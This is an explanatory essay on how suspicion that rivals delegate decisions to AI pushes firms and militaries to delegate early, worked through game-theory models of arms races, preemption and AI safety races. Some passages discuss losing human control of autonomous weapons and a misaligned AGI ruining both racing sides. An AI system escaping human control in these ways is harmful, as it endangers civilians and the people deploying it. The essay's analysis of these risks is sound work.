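# How suspicion that rivals are using AI pushes firms and militaries to delegate to it too early

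## What counts as delegating to AI too early, and how can a rival cause it?

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system make or carry out a decision that a person would otherwise make, with less human review or none. Companies delegate stock trades, for example, and armed forces delegate parts of missile defence. An organisation would normally delegate once it has enough evidence that the system works. It may delegate sooner because it believes that a competitor has done so or soon will, though it often cannot check whether this is true. Researchers have studied the problem using game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), research on arms races, and research on how firms adopt new technology.

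Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, raised the military version of this question in 2016. He supposed that competitors might "go to Terminators" while American machines were still only helping people, and asked, if the Terminators turned out to be "able to make decisions faster, even if they're bad, how would we respond?" *Ground Robotics*, a slide presentation by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, has the fullest wording but dates the remark only to May 2016. Work probably made it in a talk on 2 May at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016) and Breaking Defense's *Iron Man, Not Terminator* (2016) both covered that talk and quote Work preferring Iron Man, a machine that helps a person who stays in control, to the Terminator. Neither includes the question, so the venue is unconfirmed.

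In March 2016, Work had said that the United States would not let a machine make a lethal decision, and that it would give machines authority only where events move too fast for people to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare, NZ Herald reported. AFP's *No plans for killer US military robots... yet* (2016) reports that at the same event he raised the prospect of a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are". Scharre later summed up the position for Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Highlighting Artificial Intelligence* (2017), saying that the Pentagon does not plan to use lethal autonomous weapons but might have to if others do. The words "even if they're bad" in Work's question are important because the pressure he described comes from the opponent's speed, and would exist even if everyone agreed that people made better decisions.

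### A scale of delegation

Delegation comes in degrees. The table follows an imaginary lender up the scale, next to military examples.

| Step | A lender | An armed force |
|---|---|---|
| AI advises | Software ranks loan applications and a loan officer decides each one | Software sifts data on an enemy's organisation for analysts |
| AI acts after approval | Software prepares each loan and pays it out once an officer signs | A drone finds a target and fires once an operator approves |
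| AI acts unless vetoed | Software pays out after an hour unless an officer stops it | A ship's Aegis system shoots down incoming missiles while the crew watches and can intervene |
| AI acts alone | Software pays out and nobody reviews the loan | The Israeli Harpy drone searches for enemy radars and destroys one without asking |

AFP reported that the Pentagon was already using learning software in 2016 to study the structure of the Islamic State group. The Center for Public Integrity found that human approval was still the norm for new weapons, but that only minor modifications would let them act without it. Scharre counts at least 30 countries with human-supervised defensive systems like Aegis and Patriot. He classes the Harpy, which Israel has sold to India, Turkey, South Korea and China, as fully autonomous. Some businesses also use fully autonomous systems. Scharre told 80,000 Hours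 that in stock trading, people can't intervene within milliseconds.

Moving up a step can be very easy. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes an Aegis setting called Auto-Special. Once a crew switches it on, the system shoots down incoming warheads according to preset rules. The navy doesn't have to buy anything new, and an outsider probably wouldn't see any change.

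A system's place on the scale depends on the review that people actually carry out, so its official step can mislead. Breaking Defense (2019) reported that Work was by then less worried about robot weapons than about software that analyzes intelligence and recommends when to fire, especially nuclear missiles. Officially, such software only advises, but if the officer has neither the time nor the grounds to disagree, there is almost no human review.

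The scale measures only how much control people keep over a machine. Scharre complains in his slides that people also use "autonomy" to mean how sophisticated the machine is or what task it performs. A landmine is very simple but acts entirely alone, while a very capable model that drafts options for a general sits on the bottom step.

Buying AI and using it are both different from delegating to it. A navy can buy Aegis, and its crews can use it for years with a person ordering every shot. The navy delegates when someone turns on the automatic mode. This distinction matters for evidence because most data on companies cover purchase or use. *The Innovation Race* (Cullen, Faia and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with around 3,000 Italian firms that tested whether beliefs about competitors change a firm's plans to adopt AI and robots. A firm can adopt AI without letting it decide anything,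 so a result about adoption is weak evidence about delegation without further argument.

### When delegation is premature

An actor delegates to AI prematurely when it does so earlier than it would have chosen to based only on the evidence about the system. Because the standard is the actor's own, a cautious firm that hurried because of a competitor has delegated prematurely even if nothing goes wrong. The term doesn't cover a reckless firm that would have handed over its decisions anyway, however bad the results.

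Delegation would normally wait until operators trust the machine. Robert Work told the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020) that autonomy means delegating to a machine the ability to create courses of action and choose among them, and that the operator has to trust it to perform as trained. He said this need for trust was one of the things holding the military back. A rival can give a military a reason to delegate before that trust exists. In Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Paul Scharre said his main concern was that militaries rushing to deploy automation ahead of competitors will take needless risks and cut corners on safety.

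A weapon has no purpose without an enemy, so for armed forces the phrase "if no rival entered into the decision" should be read as excluding only the enemy's own delegation. A navy that automates its missile defences because missiles arrive faster than sailors can react would have the same reason to do so whether or not the enemy had automated anything. In Work's question, by contrast, the enemy's delegation is the whole reason to delegate.

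Hurrying to delegate can be sensible for each side and still bad for both. *My Droneski Just Ate Your Ethics* (Brecher, Niemi and Hill, 2016), an essay by two army officers and a war college professor, describes a simple case in which two combatants choose between fully autonomous weapons and weapons under human control. Neither likes full autonomy, because people might lose control of the machines. But a force that keeps human control while its enemy does not will decide more slowly and depend on communication links that the enemy can disrupt. That is the worst outcome for either side, so both choose full autonomy to avoid it.

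Once both have done so, neither has the advantage of deciding faster, but both carry the risk of malfunction. Two very fast systems reacting to each other also create a new risk. Scharre compares this with the "flash crashes" of automated stock trading and asks whether a "flash war" could follow. Brecher and colleagues expect an arms race in such weapons to make loss of human control more likely, but they still recommend that the United States acquire them.

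All this assumes that a system's owners do not yet trust it. But Scharre, in *Army of None*, his book on autonomous weapons, reports the hope that such weapons could make war more humane, because machines do not tire or seek revenge, and autopilots have made flying much safer. If a particular system does make war more humane, everyone adopting it is not a trap, and a rival who speeds up its adoption may even have done some good. The argument about premature delegation applies to the period before anyone knows whether the system has that effect.

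### Three routes from a belief to a choice

Suspicion here means how likely an actor thinks it is, without having verified it, that a rival has delegated to AI or is about to. Suspicion can change what the actor does in at least three ways.

A firm may adopt a technology because its competitors have and it fears falling behind, which Cullen and colleagues call the competitive motive. In war and trading, falling behind mostly means being slower. Scharre told Strategic Studies Quarterly that people may make better decisions about stocks than an algorithm and be better at spotting manipulation, but they "simply cannot compete" at its speed. In the gravest example, from *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a nuclear-armed state that fears an attack on its missiles before it can respond might automate more of its launch process. It could do so even if it didn't think the automation was reliable,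 as long as it thought waiting was worse.

Cullen and colleagues also describe a learning motive. Each firm has only partial evidence of how productive a new technology is, so when a competitor adopts it, that suggests the competitor's evidence was good. This is a reasonable way to learn, but it easily goes wrong when it starts from suspicion. An actor that only suspects its rival of delegating is drawing conclusions about the system from an event that may not have happened. And if the rival did delegate, but out of fear, its decision doesn't show whether the system works. Two firms acting out of fear could each wrongly conclude that the other is confident in the system.

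These two motives are hard to tell apart in data. Cullen and colleagues compared firms in more and less concentrated markets, reasoning that competition should matter less where a firm has few rivals, but the differences were too imprecise to settle much. Work's question separates the motives more clearly because he stipulated that the machines' decisions might be bad, so one could learn from the rival's choice only that the machines are fast.

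**Reputational herding.** Managers can protect their reputations by copying rivals. If a manager's AI system fails when every competitor runs a similar one, the manager can say that the whole industry made the same mistake, an excuse unavailable to someone who held back alone and lost customers. Economists call this reputational herding. It requires an audience, such as a board or a regulator, that judges the actor against its peers. It therefore fits companies better than armies, since a general who loses a battle is not excused because the enemy's machines also malfunctioned. It is also the most speculative of the three. Cullen and colleagues consider competition and learning but do not test for herding, so the support for it here is a general argument about how organisations assign blame.

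### Two games that look alike

In game theory, an actor's *best response* is the choice that serves it best given what it expects the other to do. An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every actor is already making a best response, so none gains by changing course alone. An equilibrium can still be bad for the actors in it.

If two actors can each wait or delegate, there are four possible outcomes. Two games, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, rank these outcomes differently. In the stag hunt, hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their positions, but any one of them could leave to chase a hare. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does.

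| Outcome for one actor | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both wait | Best | Second |
| It delegates, the rival waits | Second | Best |
| Both delegate | Third | Third |
| It waits, the rival delegates | Worst | Worst |

The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma differ only in the order of the top two rows. In the stag hunt, an actor does best to wait if its rival waits and to delegate if its rival delegates. Waiting together and delegating together are therefore both equilibria, and which one the actors end up in depends on what they believe about each other. In the prisoner's dilemma, an actor does best to delegate whatever its rival does, so both delegate, although both would prefer that neither had.

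Suspicion therefore doesn't change an actor's choice in a pure prisoner's dilemma, because the actor would delegate even if it were certain that its rival was waiting. Suspicion can cause delegation only if delegation is what economists call a *strategic complement*. This means that when one side does more of it, the other side wants to do more too, as in the stag hunt.

Two sides can both end up moving even when each prefers that nobody moves. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) examines why this might happen when governments decide whether to buy weapons. The political scientist Robert Jervis had used the stag hunt to describe the *security dilemma*, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others feel less safe and respond in kind. Jervis attributed the resulting spiral partly to states failing to understand it. Baliga and Sjöström agree that if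 everyone knew the game was a stag hunt, it is unclear why rational governments could not just refrain from arming. They explain the arming by *private information*. Each government knows how much it wants to arm but can only guess how much the other does, so it has to allow for some chance that the other would arm regardless.

American officials were making guesses of this kind in 2016. Breaking Defense (2016) reported that Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, feared others would be "much more ruthless" in how they used autonomy. Work offered what he called a hypothesis, quoted by Brecher and colleagues, that authoritarian regimes will drift towards total automation because they distrust their own people. His evidence was how the Soviets had conceived one of their strike systems decades earlier. General Valery Gerasimov, chief of the Russian general staff, had already predicted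 fully robotised units and, as Scharre quotes him, asked a question close to Work's from the Russian side: "What forms and means should be used against a robotized enemy?"

Brecher and colleagues call the situation "a sort of prisoner's dilemma", which seems to be the wrong name for what they describe. They blame uncertainty about the other side's decisions and say that players who know more about each other are much more likely to cooperate. That is true of a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma better information about the rival would not help, since each side does better by delegating, whatever the rival does. Baliga and Sjöström make the same distinction about talks between governments, which can be useful in their version of the security dilemma but are useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

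Which game applies depends on how much an actor would gain by delegating alone. Baliga and Sjöström note that a prisoner's dilemma becomes the more likely description when the perceived advantage of striking first is large. Speed could have the same effect on delegation. If a faster system would win outright against a rival that still waits for human approval, even an actor that trusts its rival completely may prefer to delegate first. If the gain is modest and the system unreliable, the same actor would rather wait, provided it thinks the rival will wait too.

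## How does suspecting a rival change the best time to delegate?

An actor with no rival often does best to keep waiting even after delegation has become worthwhile. Suppose a lender or a navy would gain 10 by delegating to a system and lose 20 if the system failed seriously. The chance of such a failure is 30% today and would be 5% after another year of testing and repairs. Delegating now is worth 10 − 0.30 × 20 = 4 on average, which is better than never delegating, but delegating in a year is worth 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9.

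Economists call this the real-options argument. A financial option gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something later. A firm that can postpone an investment holds a similar option, which it gives up when it invests. So the firm should make a profitable investment now only if it's worth more than the chance to decide later with better information.

*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) applies the argument to companies adopting AI. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, models one company that can deploy a system fully, run a limited pilot, or wait. Greater uncertainty about how good AI will become raises the value of waiting and of piloting, because the company can still choose not to deploy if the results are disappointing. Fast progress can also be a reason to hold back, if a system installed today would gain little from later improvements. Pilots are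 important for delegation because they let a company learn before it hands over most decisions. A lender, for example, can learn a lot by letting software decide a few hundred small loans.

Waiting is valuable only if mistakes are hard to undo and the actor learns more by waiting. A lender that could cancel its bad loans for free would delegate today and stop at the first sign of trouble. The example also leaves out the benefits the actor loses during the year of waiting. If those were worth 2, waiting would be worth 7 instead of 9.

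### The tipping suspicion

An actor may also have a rival that has already delegated. If so, an actor that waits loses a further 12, perhaps in customers or in battles against a faster enemy, so waiting is worth −3. If the actor suspects with probability *p* that the rival has delegated, waiting is worth 9 − 12*p* on average. Delegating now is worth 4 whether or not the rival has delegated.

Waiting is better as long as 9 − 12*p* is more than 4, or *p* is below 5/12 (about 42%). Above this level, called the *tipping suspicion*, delegating now looks better than waiting, so the actor delegates prematurely.

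An actor whose suspicion is 50% values waiting at 3, so it delegates and gets 4. If the true probability was only 10%, waiting was worth 7.8, and the mistaken belief lowered the actor's expected payoff by 3.8. Suspecting too little can also lower the payoff. An actor that suspects 10% when the true probability is 90% waits and gets −1.8 on average, which is 5.8 worse than delegating.

The tipping suspicion is the gain from waiting (5) divided by the loss from being second (12). The gain from waiting is the fall in failure risk multiplied by the loss from a failure. If a failure meant a loss of 40 instead of 20, waiting would gain 10 and the tipping suspicion would be 83%. If the loss stayed at 20 but another year of testing only reduced the risk from 30% to 25%, waiting would gain 1 and the tipping suspicion would be about 8%.

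Suspicion most easily hurries an actor that has little to learn by waiting, and such an actor also loses little by delegating early. Suspicion seriously harms an actor only if it is strong or the loss from being second is very large. This applies only to harm to the actor itself. If borrowers or civilians bear part of the harm from a failure, the actor ignores that part when deciding and delegates too early from their point of view.

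An actor may want to be first as well as fear coming second. Let *b* be a bonus for delegating when the rival has not. The payoff from delegating now is then 4 + *b*(1 − *p*), and the tipping suspicion becomes (5 − *b*)/(12 − *b*).

| Bonus for moving alone | Tipping suspicion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 42% |
| 2 | 30% |
| 4 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 0% |

With a bonus of 5, delegating while the rival waits has a payoff of 9, the same as when both wait. Above 5, the actor delegates even if it is sure the rival is waiting, and its beliefs about the rival no longer matter. The game is the stag hunt of the previous section when the bonus is between 0 and 5, and the prisoner's dilemma when it is above 5.

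The example takes suspicion as given. A rival that reasons the same way will also be suspicious, and each side's suspicion can increase the other's, as the next section explains.

### Preemption

The example allows only two dates. When actors can choose any date, a bonus for going first can bring the decision forward by years. In Reinganum's *On the diffusion of new technology* (1981), a firm considering a cost-saving technology may pay less if it adopts later, but a rival that adopts first profits at its expense. The model assumes that firms commit to their adoption dates in advance.

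*Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms that can watch each other and respond at once. If a firm knows that its rival will adopt in year 15, it does better by adopting slightly earlier. The rival can work this out and plans to move earlier still, which gives the firm a reason to move before that. Acting early to avoid being second is called *preemption*. The planned date keeps moving earlier until adoption is so expensive that going first is no better than following. One firm adopts then, and the other follows much later.

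Steg (2015) illustrates the model in *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* with numbers that let us calculate when firms adopt. The technology initially costs 1, its price falls by about 8% a year, and the interest rate is 2%. Firms earn nothing before they adopt. A lone adopter earns 0.03 a year, and each firm earns 0.012 a year once both have adopted. A firm without a rival would adopt in about year 15, when the price has fallen to 0.30. With a rival, the first firm adopts in about year 7 and pays 0.56. The second waits until about year 26 and does just as well as the first.

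In Steg's other numerical example, the first firm to adopt has a smaller advantage. Both firms already earn 0.006 a year from the old technology, and a lone adopter earns 0.022. Each firm does better if both adopt together in about year 35 than if it goes first at any date, so both can be willing to wait. Preemption in about year 13 is also an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Tirole prove more generally that late joint adoption is an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough.

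Each firm in this model hurries because it knows exactly what its rival would do. Some doubt about the rival can slow the race. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, supposes that each firm sees some chance that its rival is an imitator, which never adopts first. A firm that holds back then looks more like an imitator, so its rival feels less need to hurry. This gives even a firm that wants to lead a reason to hold back for a while.

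Even a very small doubt can make both firms wait. In a simplified version of the model, if the payoff from following rises nine-tenths as fast as the payoff from leading, and each firm thinks there is a 1% chance that its rival is an imitator, both hold back for the first 63% of the time between the preemption date and the best date for going first.

Hendricks also cites laboratory experiments by McKelvey and Palfrey on a similar game. Theory predicts that the first player will end the game immediately, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games. People seem to preempt each other much less than the pure theory implies, and a belief that there was a small chance the other player wouldn't move first explained their behaviour well. In decisions about delegation, uncertainty can therefore alarm an actor that would otherwise have thought its rival was waiting, or reassure one that would otherwise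 have been sure its rival was about to move.

### Racing, or letting the rival go first

These older models are about technologies that get cheaper with time. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study AI systems that may turn out to be unsafe. Two identical firms each decide whether to deploy in the first of two periods. A safe system earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a disaster for which the firm is partly liable. Once a firm deploys, everyone learns whether its system is safe, and the firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. A firm that holds back can run a private test, which never flags a safe system as unsafe but may miss an unsafe one.

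If one firm deploys a safe system early and the other enters later, the early firm keeps more than half of the market. Choi and colleagues justify this head start on the grounds that users provide data, a good model helps build the next one, and customers have trouble switching. They also allow for the two systems being similar, so that if one is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too.

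Suppose first that tests are perfect and that deploying early loses money on average. The firms' combined profits are then highest if both wait, since deployment would teach them nothing that a test wouldn't. But each firm values a head start over the other. If the head start is worth more than the expected first-period loss, both deploy early whatever they believe about each other. If it is worth between half the loss and the whole loss, both waiting and both deploying are equilibria. Choi and colleagues call the equilibrium in which both deploy a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out". If the head start is worth less than half the loss, both wait.

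The paper doesn't include the level of suspicion at which deploying early becomes better than waiting, but its payoffs imply one. Suppose each system has a 55% chance of being unsafe, and a disaster costs a firm as much as a safe system earns in one period. A firm that deploys alone then expects to lose 10% of that amount in the first period (0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10). Suppose also that the early firm keeps 80% of the market and that both periods count equally.

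| Correlation between the systems | Chance that both are safe | Value of the head start | Tipping suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.06 | 79% |
| 0.25 | 26% | 0.08 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 1 | 45% | 0.14 | None: always deploys |

The race to delegate is worse when rivals use similar AI systems, because a head start helps only against a rival that stays in the market. If the systems are unrelated, there's a good chance that the rival will have to leave because its system proves unsafe, whoever went first. But if one of two similar systems is safe, the other probably is too, and the firms will have to share the market. This worry is realistic because many companies now build on the same few AI models.

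These numbers depend on the assumption that two firms in one market split the first-period loss as well as the customers, which limits how far they apply to other settings. With perfect tests, this split is the only reason the rival's deployment makes a firm keener to deploy. The assumption makes some sense for lenders, since a lender with half the customers makes half as many bad loans, but little sense for an armed force, whose accidents don't halve when the enemy automates too.

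Choi and colleagues also find that firms can deploy too little instead of racing. When tests are poor and the systems are alike, a firm can learn from a rival's deployment whether its own system is likely to be safe, without taking the risk itself. Each firm may then hold back in the hope that the other will go first, even when their combined profits would be higher if someone deployed. With identical systems and the payoffs used above, firms can deploy too little if the test catches fewer than about four in five unsafe systems, and they can race if it catches more. Better tests encourage racing here because they make waiting the best joint plan, while each firm is still tempted by a head start. Hendricks similarly finds that when the technology may fail and the gain from moving first is small, each firm waits too long, trying to get the other to go first.

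A firm can learn from a rival's early use of AI only if it can see the result. In the model of Choi and colleagues, everyone finds out whether the early system was safe. An actor that merely suspects its rival of delegating usually sees no result, so it fears being second without learning whether the system is safe. Firms should therefore be more willing to wait for each other when selling products to the public than when delegating internal decisions.

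### When everyone shares the disaster

So far, the assumption has been that an actor that waits is safe if its rival's system fails. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, drops this assumption. Tan considers artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work, and assumes that a misaligned AGI would ruin both the side that deployed it and its rival.

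Let the prize be *V*, the chance that the system is safe π, the cost of deploying *I*, and the damage to each side from a disaster *D*. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- following: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both, so it cancels when an actor compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

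For example, suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe, with a deployment cost of 10, a disaster cost of 100 to each side and a prize of 20. The expected payoff is 16 − 20 − 10 = −14 for going first and −20 for following. An actor that expects its rival to deploy will therefore deploy first, even though it expects a net loss. This happens for any prize between 12.5 and 37.5, a range Tan calls the "suicide region". If the disaster cost were 1,000, the range would be 12.5 to 262.5. Tan concludes that a greater catastrophe doesn't deter the race and even widens the range of prizes for which actors race at an expected loss.

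This conclusion depends heavily on Tan comparing going first only with following, which leaves out the case where both sides wait. If neither side deploys, there is no disaster and each gets 0, much better than the −14 from going first. Let *p* now be the chance that the rival deploys if the actor holds back. Waiting has an expected payoff of −20*p*, so going first is better only if *p* is above 14/20, or 70%. With a disaster loss of 1,000, the threshold is 194/200, or 97%. When both sides can wait, a worse disaster therefore raises the level of suspicion needed to make an actor go first.

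Tan argues that the race has already begun, so an actor should assume its rival will accelerate. This amounts to setting suspicion at 100%. The assumption may be right for some races, but a claim about what the rival will do needs evidence. Tan acknowledges that in a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where the players choose before the race begins, cooperation is stable when the harm from misalignment exceeds the first mover's advantage.

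Shared disasters can also deter firms from racing in a richer model. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continuously choose how fast to develop AI, and each can see and respond to the other's progress. When AI gets ahead of safety research, both face a growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. In equilibria where firms respond only to the current state of the race, they always race if the risk is low and may either race or hold back if it is intermediate. If it is high, holding back is an equilibrium and racing is not. In a related game in *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. These results rely on firms observing each other, and Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when progress is hidden.

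Tan's band also exists only if a disaster hurts both sides equally and the winner takes nearly all of the prize. If a failure hurt only the side that deployed, the disaster term would no longer cancel and the band would vanish. In the example, it would also vanish if the follower received 40% of the prize. Automated lending meets neither condition. Tan suggests autonomous weapons as another case, which is plausible if the failure is an accidental nuclear war but much less so if it is a drone attacking its own side.

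Tan identifies a kind of suspicion that the simpler examples miss: an actor may suspect its rival of being careless and believe that its own system is safer. If the actor thinks the rival's system is only 70% likely to be safe, it loses 30 on average by letting the rival go first, instead of 20. The tipping suspicion in the example then falls from 70% to 47%. Tan calls this extra incentive to go first a "saviour premium", and argues that it makes the actors most worried about catastrophe the keenest to go first. Even here, if both sides can wait, raising the loss from a disaster to 1,000 brings the tipping suspicion back up to 65%. But it never rises above two-thirds, because an actor that distrusts its rival's safety measures doesn't need to be certain that the rival will move.

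### Gambling from behind

The rivals discussed so far have been equally advanced. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) ask when states, especially those that are behind, deploy a risky technology before learning how to make it safer. They find that a lagging state gambles on an unsafe technology if it is not too far behind and the two states are highly adversarial. If the hostility is moderate or the lagging state is not very capable, it holds back unless it catches up.

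A simple calculation shows why both conditions matter. Suppose that, for each side, winning the race is worth 0, losing it is worth −60 and a disaster is worth −100. The laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys an unfinished system, it has a 30% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 60% chance of losing. Deploying then has an expected value of −10 − 36 = −46, which is better than −60. If losing were worth only −10, as it might be against a friendly state, the expected value of deploying would be −16 and the laggard would do better to wait. If the laggard were so far behind that its chance of winning was 5%, with the same risk of disaster, the expected value of deploying would be −61, slightly worse than losing for certain.

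A state that is behind and catches up can hope to win without taking such a risk. Stafford and colleagues therefore find that a closer race can reduce the danger to both sides when they are bitter enemies. A state gambles because it believes it is behind, so overestimating its rival could lead it to gamble by mistake. Better information about capabilities might prevent this, but it can also have the opposite effect, as a later section discusses.

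Stafford and colleagues also warn that when states are not yet using the riskiest technologies, safety improvements may tempt them to start, which can cancel or even reverse the benefit. Economists call this *risk compensation*.

For example, suppose the lender or navy from the beginning of this section has a suspicion of 20%. That is below the tipping suspicion of 42%, so it waits a year and then runs a 5% risk of failure. If engineers reduce today's risk from 30% to 10%, while next year's stays at 5%, delegating now is worth 8, waiting can add at most 1 to that, and the tipping suspicion falls to about 8%. The actor now delegates immediately and runs a 10% risk, twice what it would have run without the improvement. It expects to be better off, because waiting was worth only 6.6 to it, but anyone else whom a failure would hurt is worse off. If its suspicion were 60%, it would have delegated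 today anyway, and the same improvement would cut its risk from 30% to 10%.

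## Can suspicion alone start a spiral that nobody wants?

Two rivals that suspect each other could start a spiral. *Three Types of Spirals*, by the political scientist Stephen Van Evera, defines a spiral as any conflict in which each side's hostile behaviour provokes more from the other. Since the 1950s, researchers have tried to work out whether a spiral can start between two sides that would both rather leave each other alone.

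### Fear of the other side's fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1958) asked whether a small chance of attack could grow through a "multiplier" effect, as each side fears what the other fears. Schelling (1980) illustrates this in *The Strategy of Conflict* with a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, the householder may think the burglar thinks so, and either could fire even though both only wanted to defend themselves.

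This intuition mostly failed when Schelling put it into mathematics. In his example, peace is worth 1 to each side, attacking alone is worth 0.5, a mutual attack is worth 0, and holding back while the other attacks is worth −0.5. Each side also has some known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through irrationality or by mistake. If that chance is 20% for each, planning to hold back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, if the other side also plans to hold back. Both can see this, so both hold back and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%. If the chance is 80% for each, attacking is worth 0.1 and planning to hold back 0.04, so both attack for certain.

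The switch comes at 50%, a tipping suspicion like those in the previous section. Above it, war is certain, while below it, fear adds nothing to the danger, so a 20% chance of attack stays at 20%.

Schelling could recover the multiplier by changing his assumptions about how the two sides decide. People who shoot out of nervousness make each other more nervous. A committee may be more likely to vote for an attack when its members have more reason to expect one. A faulty warning system can have the same effect even if a single rational person is in charge. A state that fears attack may set its system to respond to weaker evidence, which makes it less likely to miss a real attack but more likely to launch its own on a false alarm. The other side then has more to fear and may do the same. A navy that let its crews switch on an automatic mode at weaker signs of danger could start a similar process.

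In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) applied this kind of reasoning to states that arm themselves for safety. A hunter in the stag hunt may leave his post because he doesn't understand the situation, can't resist a rabbit, or thinks another hunter is unreliable. If he voices his suspicion, the others are more likely to expect him to leave, and so to leave themselves.

Jervis thought the strongest driver of the security dilemma was the harm a state would suffer if it held back and its rival didn't. A state that could survive that harm can wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union gained a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. The two camps could therefore have been equally suspicious of the Soviet Union and still disagreed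 about whether to hurry.

Jervis partly blamed spirals on states that misunderstood them. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, Andrew Kydd (1997) showed that a state can reasonably fear a rival's military build-up without making any mistake. In his model, some states are greedy and others only want security. Each state knows its own motive, but not its rival's motive or what its rival believes about its own. A build-up is therefore evidence of greed. States that only want security can sometimes show this by not building up their militaries, and Kydd found that weak states and those facing high costs from arms races and war are especially likely to do so.

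However, Kydd's model works only if a fair number of states are greedy. Baliga and Sjöström point out that if greedy states are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. In Kydd's model, fear also grows in response to arms that the rival can see, but a rival may never see delegation.

### The multiplier effect

In Baliga and Sjöström's 2004 model, a spiral starts without misunderstanding, visible arms or many aggressors. Two rational actors decide at the same time whether to arm, without seeing each other's choice. They may differ in how much they would give up by arming. Each knows this amount for itself, which game theorists call its *type*, but knows only how the amounts are distributed among the rivals it could be facing. An actor that delegates to AI would give up whatever it could have gained by testing its system for longer.

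Actors with different potential losses have different tipping suspicions. Suppose 2% of actors would delegate even if they were sure their rival was waiting, and the share who delegate when their suspicion is *p* is 0.02 + 1.1*p*, up to a maximum of 100%. Then 13% of actors delegate at a suspicion of 10%, and 57% delegate at a suspicion of 50%.

An actor that knows these figures can infer that at least 2% of possible rivals will delegate, so its suspicion should be at least 2%. Its rivals can work this out too. If they all have a suspicion of 2%, 4.2% of them will delegate (0.02 + 1.1 × 0.02), so the actor's suspicion should be at least 4.2%. With a suspicion of 4.2%, 6.6% will delegate, and so on. The table compares this chain with one in which the share who delegate is 0.02 + 0.8*p*.

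| Step in the reasoning | Share who delegate, 0.02 + 1.1*p* | Share who delegate, 0.02 + 0.8*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 3 | 6.6% | 4.9% |
| 5 | 12.2% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 31.9% | 8.9% |
| 15 | 63.5% | 9.6% |
| 19 | 100% | 9.9% |

The first chain reaches everyone at the nineteenth step. The steps are part of an argument that both actors can follow before they choose, so neither has to do or see anything along the way. Both then delegate, although there was a 96% chance that neither would have delegated against a rival it trusted. Even the 2% who always delegate would have preferred both sides to wait, because they wanted to be ahead and neither side is ahead when both delegate.

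The second chain never gets past 10% because each extra percentage point of suspicion leads only another 0.8% of actors to delegate, compared with 1.1% in the first chain. If only 0.1% of actors were aggressive ones that always delegate, the first chain would take 49 steps instead of 19, but it would still reach everyone. It would fail to start only if there were no such actors.

Reasoning can also lower suspicion. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* (2012), Baliga and Sjöström add actors who would never arm, and describe a "dovish cascade" that starts with them. In the second chain, 18% of actors wait even if they are certain that their rival has delegated. An actor that began with a suspicion of 100% should therefore lower it to 82%. If everyone's suspicion is 82%, only 68% delegate. If suspicion then falls to 68%, only 56% delegate, and so on down to the same 10%.

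Whether a spiral is complete depends on how much actors would lose by being second. Let *c* be an actor's cost of delegating early, *d* its loss from being second and μ its gain from being alone in front. The actor delegates if *c* is no more than (1 − *p*)μ + *pd*. The lender in the previous section had *c* = 5 and *d* = 12.

Now let *F*(*c*) be the share of actors whose cost is at or below *c*. Baliga and Sjöström prove that everyone arming is the only equilibrium, however small μ is, if every possible cost satisfies

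*F*(*c*) × *d* ≥ *c*.

To see why, suppose that everyone less cautious than a given actor will delegate. The actor's chance of facing such a rival is *F*(*c*), so it expects to lose *F*(*c*) × *d* by waiting. Delegating would also give it some chance of gaining μ, so it delegates too if that expected loss is at least its cost, *c*. The same argument then applies to the next more cautious actor.

The first chain fits this model if costs are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the loss from being second is 112 and the gain from being alone in front is 2. If the less cautious half of its possible rivals delegated, an actor with a cost of 50 would expect to lose 56 by waiting. In the second chain, the loss from being second is 82, so the same actor would expect to lose only 41 by waiting and would rather wait.

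The chain also needs some actors at every level of caution. Suppose that 2% always delegate, but delegating has a cost of at least 60 for everyone else. Even if being second means losing 112, a 2% suspicion makes delegating worth only 4.2 to the others before subtracting that cost, so none of them join. Everyone delegating would still be an equilibrium, but so would almost everyone waiting. A later section discusses Baliga and Sjöström's finding that talks between the two sides can also create such a gap in levels of caution.

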